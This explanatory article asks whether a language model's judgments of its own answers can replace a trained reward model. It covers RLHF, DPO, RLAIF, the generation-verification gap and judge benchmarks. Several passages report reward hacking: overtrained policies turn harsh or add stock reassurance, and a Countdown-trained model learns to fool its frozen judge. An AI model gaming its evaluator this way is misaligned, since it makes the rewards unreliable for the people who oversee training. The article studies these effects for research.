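# Can a language model's own judgments replace an external reward model?

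## What does it mean for a model to judge its own answers, and what would that replace?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, from which it learns to continue a passage plausibly. That does not yet make it a useful assistant, because a plausible continuation of a question can be a wrong answer or another question. Developers therefore add a stage in which the model writes answers, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more probable. The score is called the reward, and the model in its role as the writer of answers is called the policy.

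A mechanical check may be enough to score a sum or a computer program. Summaries and advice are harder to score because they have no such check, so developers usually train a second network, the reward model, on human comparisons to predict which answers people would prefer. But a language model can also read two answers and judge which better fits a stated preference. If its judgments are good enough, they could serve as the reward, even when the model wrote the answers itself. Self-judgment means that the model being trained, or a copy of it, evaluates answers that the model wrote.

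### From human comparisons to a trained policy

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 using about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them (supervised fine-tuning, on about 13,000 prompts). Next, they ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, PPO, adjusted the fine-tuned model on another 31,000 prompts, with the reward model scoring every answer and no human labelling. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion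 parameters.

The last step uses a reward model because people cannot read everything a policy writes during training, while a network can process it all. Collecting rankings instead of written answers is also practical because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains. Rankings also take less effort per comparison, since one ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons.

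To turn comparisons into scores, the reward model needs an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952. It gives every answer a hidden score r and makes the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depend only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The expression on the right is the logistic function of the gap between the scores, σ(r(A) − r(B)). Equal scores give 50%, and gaps of 1, 2 and 3 give 73%, 88% and 95%. The reward model is trained on preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt with one marked as better. The loss for each pair is −ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), which is 0.31 if the winner's score is higher by 1 and 1.31 if it is lower by 1. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to reduce the total loss.

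Liu and colleagues note that pairwise data can identify only differences in reward, because the formula contains only the gap. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves all the predicted choices the same, so a reward of 4.2 is meaningful only in comparison with the rewards of other answers to that prompt.

A policy that simply maximised this score would get into trouble, since the reward model has seen a limited sample of answers and can be badly wrong about others. The training objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the policy as it stood after supervised fine-tuning:

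average reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is the average, over answers the policy writes, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer is under the policy than under the reference. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. The coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it prevents the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The same reasoning applies when a language model acts as the judge, because its scores are also imperfect, so training against them needs the penalty too.

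In the InstructGPT project, external reward models failed to predict a person's preference more than a quarter of the time, and people disagreed with each other about as often. Two contractors who labelled training data agreed 72.6% of the time. The reward models predicted the choices of the contractors whose labels they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of other contractors with 69.6%. These are 2022 figures for a reward model with 6 billion parameters, but they give an idea of the accuracy of what self-judgment would replace.

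### Training without a reward network

The penalised objective turns out to have an exact solution, and Rafailov and colleagues used it to get rid of the reward network. For any reward r, the best policy π under the penalty is the reference π₀ with its probabilities reweighted:

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here y is an answer and Z is a constant, different for each prompt, that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

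r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z

Computing Z would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. But the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and in the difference Z cancels. That leaves a loss containing only the policy and the reference, with w for the winning answer and l for the losing one:

loss = −ln σ( β × [ln(π(w)/π₀(w)) − ln(π(l)/π₀(l))] )

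This is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. Suppose that training has so far made the winning answer 7.4 times as probable as it was under the reference, a log-ratio of +2, and has cut the losing answer to 0.37 times its former probability, a log-ratio of −1. With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3. The logistic function of 0.3 is 0.574, and the loss is −ln 0.574, or 0.55. The loss was 0.69 at the start of training, when both log-ratios were zero, so the policy has improved slightly and now implies a 57% chance that the winner beats the loser. DPO weights each pair by how wrong the policy still is about it, and this pair's weight has fallen from 0.50 to 0.43, so it still influences training.

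Every policy trained this way has an implicit reward, β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)). Scoring an answer requires only its probabilities under the policy and the reference, with no additional network. The DPO paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", but DPO replaces only the separate scorer. In the original method, the preference pairs still come from human labellers.

### Letting a model write the labels

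Slightly earlier, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic made the opposite replacement in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They kept the reward network but dropped the human labels for one kind of preference, harmlessness. They objected to RLHF partly because it takes tens of thousands of labels, and no one can look through them and work out what they jointly reward. In place of the harmlessness labels, they used a short list of written principles that a person can read, the "constitution" of the title.

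The procedure has two phases. In the first, a model answers harmful requests, criticises its answers using a principle and rewrites them, and a fresh model is trained on the rewrites. The second phase introduced judging answers against stated principles as a source of reward. The policy writes two answers to a prompt. A feedback model, typically a language model that has only been pretrained, receives the conversation, one of sixteen principles and the two answers as options (A) and (B). One principle asks for the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The probabilities the feedback model assigns to the two options become the label. Bai and colleagues produced 182,831 comparisons this way, mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and then ran RLHF as before. They called the method reinforcement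 learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

So the replacement was partial. People still provided every helpfulness label, as well as the principles and worked examples in the judging prompt. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google took the replacement further in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. In their standard version, the reward model learns from AI labels alone. Their second version, direct RLAIF, has no reward model, and a language model grades each answer during reinforcement learning. One motive for removing the reward model was a problem they call staleness. A reward model learns from answers that the initial policy wrote, and as the policy changes, its answers look less and less like those.

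| Arrangement | Separate reward network? | Who supplies the preferences? |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Yes | People |
| DPO as first proposed | No | People |
| Constitutional AI | Yes | People for helpfulness, a model for harmlessness |
| RLAIF, standard form | Yes | A model |
| Direct RLAIF | No, a language model grades directly | A model |

Removing the reward network is easy to confuse with removing the human annotation. The first mostly simplifies the engineering, since there is one fewer model to train and keep in memory and less trouble with it going out of date, while the second changes the standard the policy learns to meet. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, similarly separate how an algorithm uses feedback from where the standard behind that feedback comes from. They are cautious about claims that the standard is independent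 of people. A judge that applies a human-written rubric still gets its standard from humans, even if no human ever reads an answer. They class evaluators that a model trains for itself as a boundary case, because many of these keep a supervised starting point, human-written prompts or a judging format that someone designed.

AI labels are attractive because they are cheap. Lee and colleagues estimated that they cost less than a tenth as much as human labels, and *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) reports about five cents a judgment, a fifteenth of the human price in an earlier study.

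The standard worry about AI ratings is that their errors don't average out. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) models a human rating as the true reward plus random noise that averages to zero, and an AI rating as the true reward plus a bias that depends on the input, such as one that favors long or confident answers. If the noise in one human rating has a standard deviation of 1, averaging a hundred independent ratings reduces it to 0.1. Averaging a million AI ratings would leave a bias of 0.3 towards long answers unchanged.

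Human errors can be systematic too, though. Bai and colleagues report that their crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful questions, and that their earlier assistant had learned to be evasive as a result. More labels of the same sort would not have removed that error. The contrast between noisy humans and biased machines should probably be replaced with a weaker one, which is that a policy judging itself makes its errors with the same weights that wrote the answers, while crowdworkers do not.

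### How a judgment becomes a reward

The training algorithm needs a score for each answer, or at least a judgment of which of two answers is better, and a language model can provide either in several ways.

The simplest method is to ask the model to grade an answer. For example, the prompt in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) builds a score out of five by adding a point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Whole-number grades are coarse, so good answers tend to tie. Lee and colleagues get a finer grade by averaging the scores from 1 to 10, weighting each by the probability the model gives it. If the model gives 7 a probability of 0.5, 8 a probability of 0.3 and 9 a probability of 0.2, the grade is 3.5 + 2.4 + 1.8 = 7.7. They then rescale the grade to lie between −1 and 1, so 7.7 becomes 0.49 if the rescaling is linear.

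Alternatively, the judge sees two answers and chooses between them. Here too, the probabilities contain more information than the choice alone. Lee and colleagues end the prompt where the model must write "1" or "2" and read off the log-probability of each. If these are −0.4 and −1.5, normalizing the probabilities to sum to one gives the first answer 75% and the second 25%. The difference of 1.1 between the log-probabilities is the log odds, which under Bradley-Terry equals the gap in reward between the two answers, so the comparison is already in the units a reward model would produce.

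Asking the judge to reason first makes its probabilities less informative. By the end of a written argument, the model has usually settled on an option, and the probability it assigns to that option is close to 1 whether or not the case was clear. Bai and colleagues got better behaviour by limiting these probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Without that limit, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

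A judge's verdict can also depend on the order in which the answers appear. Suppose a judge gives answer A a probability of 0.70 when A comes first and 0.40 when A comes second. It chooses A in the first run and B, with 0.60, in the second, so it picks whichever answer comes first. A consistent judge would have given B 0.30 in the second run. This change of verdict when the same two answers trade places is a presentation flip. The common remedy, which Lee and colleagues use, is to run both orders and average the results. Here the average for A is 0.55, which looks like a slight preference for A even though the verdict flipped.

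Averaging the scores from the two orders cancels the effect of position but also hides it. A judge that returned 0.55 in both orders would get the same average, but its score would reflect a weak preference between the answers themselves. Lee and colleagues train their reward model on the soft label, so an average of 0.55 has little effect. The DPO loss takes only a winner and a loser, so A enters the data as the winner just as it would have with 0.99. A stricter rule is to count the pair as a tie and discard it if the preferred answer changes with the order. Lee and colleagues found that position affects smaller judges more, which matters for self-judgment because the policy judging its own answers is often a small model.

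With more than two answers, the judge can run a tournament. In a round-robin, it compares every answer with every other, and each answer's reward is its share of wins. Eight answers need 28 comparisons, or 56 if each pair is judged in both orders. A knockout finds a winner in 7 comparisons but gives little information about the other answers. Yang and colleagues describe recent systems that use repeated comparisons like these when individual grades don't distinguish between the answers to a prompt.

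However, a judge's grades and comparisons can disagree. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong et al., 2024) points out that a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, but fail to prefer the first when it sees them together. It may also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of Bradley-Terry scores can represent this cycle, because r(A) would have to be greater than itself. A round-robin hides the cycle by giving each of the three answers one win and the same reward.

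A rubric splits a judgment into separate criteria. For a summary, the developer might require that it name the main finding, add nothing absent from the original, and stay under a hundred words. The judge checks each criterion, and the reward is the share or weighted sum of those met. An ordinary program can check the word count. One system in the survey by Yang and colleagues derives a separate checklist from each instruction and gives each item to an AI judge or a program. Rubrics make the standard visible, but whoever writes the list must still decide what makes an answer good. In some recent systems, a model writes the criteria and keeps revising them during training.

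Finally, one can use the model's own likelihoods instead of asking it for a judgment. One such signal is DPO's implicit reward, which measures how much more probable an answer is under the trained policy than under the reference model. Another is plain likelihood, the average log-probability of an answer's tokens, which needs no reference model. The two are not interchangeable, because the implicit reward depends on the preferences the policy was trained on, while plain likelihood measures how expected the text is. Yang and colleagues warn that a high probability does not show that an answer is correct.

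GRPO, an optimiser that Yang and colleagues describe as widely used for reasoning models, samples a group of answers to each prompt. It then adjusts each answer's grade by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Grades of 6, 7, 7 and 8 become −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, and so do grades of 7, 8, 8 and 9. A judge that is equally generous to every answer therefore does no harm here, but generosity that varies between answers to the same prompt, such as an extra point for length, does harm because it changes which answers training reinforces.

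### How independent is the judge?

All these formats work with any judge, but judges differ in how closely they are tied to the policy. The most closely tied is the live judge, which shares the policy's changing weights, so each update to the policy also updates the judge. Yuan and colleagues chose this deliberately, hoping the model's judging would improve along with its writing. Sharing weights also means that a mistake training introduces into the writing can appear in the judging.

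A frozen judge is a copy of the model that training leaves unchanged. In the helpfulness experiment with direct RLAIF, Lee and colleagues used the policy's starting checkpoint as the judge. *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) does something similar, using the frozen reference model that DPO already requires as the judge. A frozen judge applies the same standard throughout training, but it also keeps every blind spot that the policy had at the start.

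Using another model from the same family as the judge is further from self-judgment, such as when a large version of Google's PaLM 2 judges the answers of a very small one. The large version has more knowledge, but the two presumably share much of their training and may share tendencies as a result. Using an unrelated, stronger model is further still, as when GPT-4's ratings train a policy built on Meta's Llama 2. Using a reward model trained on human labels is the furthest from self-judgment.

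Strictly speaking, a model judges its own answers only when the judge is the live model or a frozen copy of it. Results from a larger or unrelated judge are evidence for a different claim, that AI labels can replace human ones. Papers do not always distinguish the two claims.

The order is also imprecise, because a judge can be independent in its weights or in its evidence. The InstructGPT reward models started from a supervised version of GPT-3, with the output layer replaced by one that produces a score, so the "external" reward model was closely related to the policy. Its independence came from the human rankings, which held information about the answers that no copy of GPT-3 had contributed. An unrelated judge has separate weights but may add no new human evidence about the task. Greater independence also doesn't guarantee accuracy. A capable frozen copy of the policy could well judge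 better than a small reward model trained on a few thousand careless labels.

### Three tests of a substitute

The most direct test of a judge is to count how often its choices match held-out human labels on the same pairs of answers. The largest PaLM 2 model that Lee, Phatale and colleagues tried matched human choices between summaries 78.0% of the time, and an earlier study had found that people agreed with each other 73–77% of the time on that dataset. The comparison slightly favors the judge, because Lee, Phatale and colleagues kept only the pairs on which the human annotator was confident. Agreement is easy to measure and exposes a very poor judge early, but it counts all errors equally, even though consistent errors steer training toward whatever the judge wrongly prefers and random ones mostly slow it down.

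The second test is the quality of the policy that the judge trains, which is measured by running the training and asking people to compare the resulting answers. A judge that agrees with people less often can still train a policy that people like nearly as much. The smallest PaLM 2 model matched human choices only 62.7% of the time, about 15 percentage points below the largest. When each labelled the training data for the same kind of policy, people preferred the result to the supervised starting model in 68% of cases with the small judge and 71% with the large one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Accuracy may still matter, because in another experiment Lee, Phatale and colleagues trained two policies that differed only in how well the labels agreed with people, and the better labels produced a clearly better policy. They consider two policies too few to settle the matter.

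The third is robustness as optimisation continues. A held-out set contains the sort of answer that some model wrote before training began, and a win rate describes one policy at one moment. But during training the policy keeps moving towards whatever the judge scores highly, including answers that nobody thought to put in a test. This can lead to reward hacking, where the measured reward rises but the quality it was meant to measure does not. In a mild case from the first RLAIF experiments, Bai and colleagues found that policies trained for too long became overly harsh with people who made harmful requests, or attached stock reassurance to most of their replies, telling the user "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Any one such reply might pass as kind, so catching the pattern requires scoring the policy at several points during training with a measure that the training does not use, and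 checking whether that measure diverges from the reward. With a live judge, the average score can rise because the answers got better or because the judge got more lenient, and the score alone doesn't show which happened.

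## Why might a model judge better than it writes?

The usual argument for why a policy can learn from its own judgments, or those of a copy, is that its answers vary in quality. The policy draws each token at random from a set of probabilities, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. If it can tell which attempt is better, even unreliably, training can make answers like the better one more common. The policy can therefore improve without learning to write anything new.

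### Choosing between two answers

Suppose a model answers a certain question correctly 40% of the time. It writes two independent answers and then picks the one it judges better. Both are right with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and both are wrong with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and in those cases the choice makes no difference. The remaining 0.48 is the chance of a mixed pair, with one right answer and one wrong. If a is the judge's accuracy on mixed pairs, the selected answer is right with probability

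0.16 + 0.48a

A judge that picks at random has a = 0.5, which gives 40%, the same as not selecting at all. A judge with a = 0.7 gives 49.6%, and a perfect judge gives 64%. With a = 0.4, the result is 35.2%, which is worse than keeping the first answer.

Suppose a model answers correctly with probability p, and a judge chooses between two of its independent answers. If the judge picks the correct answer with probability a when only one is correct, selection changes accuracy by 2p(1 − p)(a − ½). Selection helps if a is above one half and hurts if it is below, so even a poor judge can be useful. The effect is larger when more pairs contain one correct and one wrong answer. A judge with a = 0.7 adds 9.6 percentage points when p is 40%, but only 1.9 points when p is 95% and 0.8 points when p is 2%.

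The 40% has to be the model's chance of answering a single question correctly. A model that always gets 40% of questions right and always fails the other 60% has the same average, but it never produces both a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Even if its judge labelled every answer correctly as right or wrong, using it to choose between answers would not raise the model's accuracy. Many tests of self-judgment measure how well a model separates right answers from wrong ones across different questions, and a model can do well on those just by recognising which questions are hard.

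### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give a definition that avoids this problem. Let J(f) be the average quality of the answers that model f writes. A judge g scores each answer, and a rule w turns the score into a weight of zero or more. Multiplying the probability of each answer y by its weight, and rescaling so that the probabilities for each prompt add up to one, gives a reweighted model f′:

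f′(y) ∝ f(y) × w(g's score for y)

The generation-verification gap is the improvement that the reweighting brings:

gap(f, g) = J(f′) − J(f)

When f and g are the same model, the gap measures how much the model could gain from its own judgment. The weighting rule w depends on the training method. A developer who discards every answer scoring below a threshold uses weights of 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty uses exp(score/β), the same reweighting from which DPO is derived. In the example above, a judge with a = 0.7 produces a gap of 0.096. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each prompt by the largest possible improvement, here 0.096/0.6 = 0.16. The policy still has to learn the reweighted distribution, and any error in learning it reduces the gain.

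Other researchers use the same name more loosely, for the difference between a model's accuracy at checking answers and its accuracy at producing them. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) compares how well a model answers "What is the capital of France?" with how well it answers "Is Paris the capital of France?" This looser gap can be large even when the stricter one is zero, as with the model that always fails on the same 60% of questions.

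Davidson and colleagues distinguish three reasons to expect checking an answer to be easier than producing one. In computational problems, a solution can be hard to find but quick to verify. In the number puzzle Countdown, for example, a player might have to make 19 from 2, 3, 5 and 7. Finding (7 × 3) − 2 takes a search through many expressions, while checking it takes two operations. With facts, people can often recognise a name that they can't recall, and a model needs only a yes or a no to check a name but has to get a whole sequence of tokens right to produce one. With matters of taste, a reader can admire prose that she could not write. Even where an easy way to check exists, a given model may not have learned it.

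### How can a closed loop improve anything?

One objection comes from the data-processing inequality, a result in information theory that processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about its source. If a policy trains on answers it wrote and judged itself, everything in the loop comes from its own weights and the prompts, so the trained model can't contain more information about the world than those already did.

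In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) accept that self-training adds no information, but argue that the bottleneck is computation. A model may contain knowledge that is hard to extract. By analogy, the number 8,051 determines its prime factors, so telling someone that they are 83 and 97 adds no information in the technical sense. But finding the factors takes a search, while checking them takes only one multiplication. Self-training could likewise do the search once and store the result in the model's weights.

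They call this sharpening: shifting a model's probability towards the answers that score highest on some measure computed from the model itself. The model's own grade of an answer would qualify, but their proofs use a simpler measure, the log-probability of the whole answer.

Even this simple score can identify an answer the model doesn't easily produce. Suppose a model begins its answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A it is evenly split between two continuations, and after B there is only one. The answer that begins with B has a probability of 0.4, and the other two have 0.3 each. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step, starts with A and misses the most likely answer. A long answer has too many possible continuations to check them all. Computing the probability of an answer that is already written is easy, but finding the most likely answer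 is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning no one knows an efficient method that always works.

The simplest sharpening algorithm samples N answers to each prompt, keeps the most likely one, and fine-tunes the model on those answers. Huang and colleagues prove that this works if the model already gives the best answer with reasonable probability, a condition they call coverage. If that probability is 1%, a hundred samples include the best answer 63% of the time, and three hundred include it 95% of the time. If it is one in a billion, sampling is impractical. The proof also assumes that the network can represent the distribution it must learn. For a version based on DPO, they also need a clear margin between the most likely answer and the next. A variant that explores deliberately doesn't need coverage, but it works only for model classes with helpful structure.

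"Best" in these theorems means highest-scoring by the model's own measure. The proofs show that training can reach the answers a model rates highest, but not that those answers are good. Huang and colleagues tested that separately by choosing the likeliest of up to 50 answers on tasks that included school mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions. This always did better than taking one random sample, and often better than greedy decoding. In some cases, accuracy fell as they sampled more answers. Sometimes this was because the model was too weak for its probabilities to be a useful guide to which answers were correct. In other cases, the score favoured short answers, because every extra token lowers an answer's probability, and the short answers left out reasoning the model needed.

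Training on the selected answers helped too. Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, was 19% more accurate on a set of hard mathematics problems than its original version with greedy decoding, but only 2% more accurate on an easier set. These figures probably overstate the benefit, because Huang and colleagues chose combinations of model and task that already looked promising and reported the best checkpoint from each run. They also didn't test a model prompted to act as a judge, so the results support the general mechanism more than they support self-judgment in particular.

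### Early evidence for and against

The idea that models can assess their own answers predates this theory. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters answer trivia, arithmetic, coding and other questions. They then showed each model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and measured the probability the model assigned to "true". Answers rated above 50% were correct considerably more often than answers overall, and the difference grew with model size. The models needed worked examples to do this well. Without them, the probabilities were mostly near 50% and matched the actual success rates poorly.

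This result is encouraging, but the test compares answers to different questions, so part of the effect may come from models identifying questions they can't answer. That ability helps a model decide when to abstain, but doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same prompt. Kadavath and colleagues also found that models of every size judged answers from smaller models more easily than answers from larger ones. They suggest that a model's own answers are hard for it to judge because they lie close to the boundary of what it judges valid. On short-answer tasks, showing the model five of its attempts before asking it to judge one of them improved its judgment.

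Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, ran a test closer to what training requires. Their OpenAI models wrote two answers to the same question and chose one, and the researchers compared the chosen answer with an average one, as in the calculation above. Selection helped on a summarisation task and four artificial tasks, except where the model couldn't do the task at all. But the models had learned to judge from outside labels, which came from humans for the summarisation task and from hand-written programs for the artificial ones. The result therefore supports selection by a policy's own weights, but doesn't show that it works without outside labels. Saunders and colleagues also warn that "Evaluation is not always easier than generation". Judging a proposal for dealing with climate change, for instance, raises economic questions that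 may be as hard as the original one.

Two later papers gave reasons to doubt that models have this advantage. West, Lu and colleagues, in *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), proposed that a model's ability to generate may not depend on a matching ability to understand, and found support for this in both language and images, though results varied between tasks. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, point out that this work asked models to pick the true answer from among distractors, and a model might not have written the true answer itself.

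Jiang and colleagues therefore had each model sample several answers and pick the best, then compared its pick with a random one. In 54 of 56 comparisons, the model's pick was not a statistically significant improvement. Some models did much worse with their own picks. On trivia, for example, Llama 2 7B scored 37.1% with random picks and 20.2% with its own. The strongest models tended to gain a little, and GPT-4-turbo rose from 93.6% to 94.3% on school mathematics.

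These results rule out large, dependable gains for those models in that set-up, but they don't show that the gap is zero. A model that is right 93.6% of the time rarely produces a set with both right and wrong answers, and sampling at a fairly low temperature makes such sets rarer still because the answers are more alike. A gain of 0.7 points is 11% of the possible 6.4. Jiang and colleagues note that picking the single best answer is harder than ranking a clearly good answer above a clearly bad one, and a preference pair needs only the second. When they replaced the wrong answers with sillier ones, the models chose much better, which fits the finding by Kadavath and colleagues that a model's own mistakes are unusually hard for it to spot.

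### Where the gap appears

Part of the disagreement comes from differences between tasks and models. Song and colleagues measured the gap between judging and writing by drawing 128 answers to each question from models that had not been fine-tuned. On mathematics, the smallest models had no gap under nearly every judging method, although they got some answers right. Medium and large models had a positive gap if they reasoned before giving a verdict. With the more stable judging methods, the relative gap grew with pretraining compute.

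| Qwen 2 model | Trivia: accuracy | Trivia: gap | Sudoku: accuracy | Sudoku: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 13.9% | 0.0 points | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
| 7B | 29.1% | 0.8 points | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| 72B | 41.5% | 0.3 points | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

The table gives Song and colleagues' results for trivia questions and four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. The trivia gap, measured for a judge that keeps the best-rated 80% of answers, was tiny at every model size. Song and colleagues suggest that a model that hasn't learned a fact can't check it either. In Sudoku, selection roughly tripled the largest model's accuracy but didn't help the smaller models, which apparently couldn't check a grid reliably even though the rules are simple.

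They also found that the gap grew when a more capable judge assessed the same policy, and shrank when the same judge assessed a more capable policy, presumably because that policy's errors were harder to detect. So a positive gap shows that a model's own judgments can be useful, but a stronger outside judge may still be more useful.

More recent work on facts looks more encouraging than the trivia result. Davidson and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts and found that the models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it, though further training usually closed the gap. They then tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 on real facts that vary in how often they appear on the web. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the correct score 50% of the time, accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. If it judges a correct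 and a false score separately, and chooses at random when it accepts or rejects both, it picks the correct one 84% of the time.

With a = 0.84 and p = 0.5, the formula would give 67%. But the researchers supplied all the scores that the models judged, and a model may find it easier to reject a false score someone else made up than one it would have written itself. Davidson and colleagues didn't test selection among a model's own answers, so their result doesn't refute the near-zero gap on trivia. They also found that more reasoning effort did not eliminate the difference between verifying and producing facts. When they trained the open models on a changed fact, the models produced the new answer but still accepted the old one as well. A judge in that state would choose almost at random between a current answer and an outdated one.

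Where checking is mostly calculation, models have judged enough better than they write to train on their own judgments. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 7B on Countdown, with a frozen copy of the model marking each answer right or wrong. The trained model improved by about 20% with the most explicit of four judging prompts, as much as when an ordinary program did the marking, but it learned to fool the judge with the other three. On simple integrals, the judge wrongly passed about 10% of answers and wrongly failed about 10%, and the trained model still improved. That improvement is consistent with the error rates. If a judge passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones on every question, and a coin flip breaks ties, it picks the right answer from a pair of one right and one wrong 90% of the time (0.81 + 0.09 = 0.9).

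Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with a definite answer, where a mechanical check could often have replaced the judge. Little of it comes from tasks such as summaries and advice, for which developers need a reward model. The summarisation result from Saunders and colleagues supports a gap between judging and writing, but their judge was trained on human labels. Jiang and colleagues tested models on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended requests graded by GPT-4, and found that having a model choose among its own answers changed its score by between −0.51 and +0.19 on a ten-point scale. The evidence that models judge better than they write is therefore weakest for open-ended tasks, where self-judgment would be most useful.

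### What selection cannot supply

If selection helps once, a developer can train on the selected answers and repeat the process. If *a* stays at 0.7, the 40% in the example would become 49.6%, then 59.6%, then 69.2%, and eventually approach 100%. But Song and colleagues found that the gap almost vanished after two or three rounds on school mathematics, at about the same rate for models of different sizes. Some of the first-round gain also came from the models learning to put their answers in the format the test required, rather than from judgment.

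They also found that, as the rounds went on, a single answer became more likely to be right, but a large batch of answers became less likely to contain a right one. A judge whose accuracy varies from question to question would produce this pattern. Suppose a model starts at 40% on every question, and its judge has a = 0.7 on half of them and a = 0.4 on the other half. If the policy learns the selected answers perfectly, three rounds raise its accuracy to 69% on the first half and lower it to 26% on the second. Average accuracy rises from 40% to 48%, but the chance that ten attempts include a right answer falls from 99.4% to 97.7%, because correct answers become rarer on the questions where the judge tends to prefer wrong ones. With more rounds, the model would end up always right on the first half and always wrong on the second, with no mixed pairs left.

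The no-new-information objection therefore limits improvement but doesn't rule it out. Selection can make a model reliable at things it does only occasionally, provided it judges them better than chance. Where the model holds a consistent misconception, a is below one half and selection entrenches the mistake. Where the model has never encountered the relevant information, it has nothing to select. Davidson and colleagues found that models never became able to both produce and verify winning lottery numbers, which few websites repeat, whatever the year of the draw. Information about preferences can also be missing. A model has read a lot about what people generally like in an answer, but if nothing in its training data or prompt records whether a particular company's customers want short replies, someone has to ask them.

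## How accurate are language models as judges, from task to task?

Using a judge to choose between two answers improves a policy only if the judge picks the better one more than half the time, and how often it does so depends heavily on the task. Researchers measure this with benchmarks, which are sets of answers whose relative quality they already know. They score the same answers with language models prompted to act as judges and with reward models trained on preference pairs. Comparing the results gives a first idea of how much accuracy a developer would gain or lose by replacing a reward model with a prompted language model.

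### How the main benchmarks work

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, most of them real user requests that no earlier benchmark had used. In five of the six domains, each prompt comes with one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%. This is harder than choosing between two answers. If a judge preferred the good answer to any single bad one 90% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would pick the good one out of four only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

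*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a polished style distracts reward models from errors. For most of its roughly 1,300 prompts, GPT-4o wrote both a right and a wrong answer. Each answer has a short version, a detailed version, and a detailed version with formatting such as headings and lists. A pair is "easy" if the right answer has the richer style, "normal" if the styles match, and "hard" if the wrong answer has the richer style. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat, 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" wrongly replacing "superposition", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence.

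*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) uses 350 difficult questions with known answers, taken from college-level exams, logic puzzles, mathematics competitions and programming contests. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the researchers kept one right and one wrong answer to each. A prompted judge sees each pair in both orders and gets no credit if its two verdicts conflict. A judge that guesses at random therefore scores 25%, and one that always picks the first answer scores zero. A reward model scores each answer separately, so order can't change its verdict, and random scores would give it 50%. Comparisons on JudgeBench therefore favour reward models, especially over small judges that are sensitive to order.

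### Accuracy by kind of task

The table gives RewardBench 2 scores, in percent, for a trained reward model and two prompted frontier models. The reward model is from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, has 8 billion parameters, and is built on Meta's Llama 3.1.

| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2 (trained) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (prompted) | Claude Opus 4 (prompted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
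| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 89.8 | 74.9 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| Focus (staying on topic) | 98.4 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 81.1 | 83.7 |
| Average | 84.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 |

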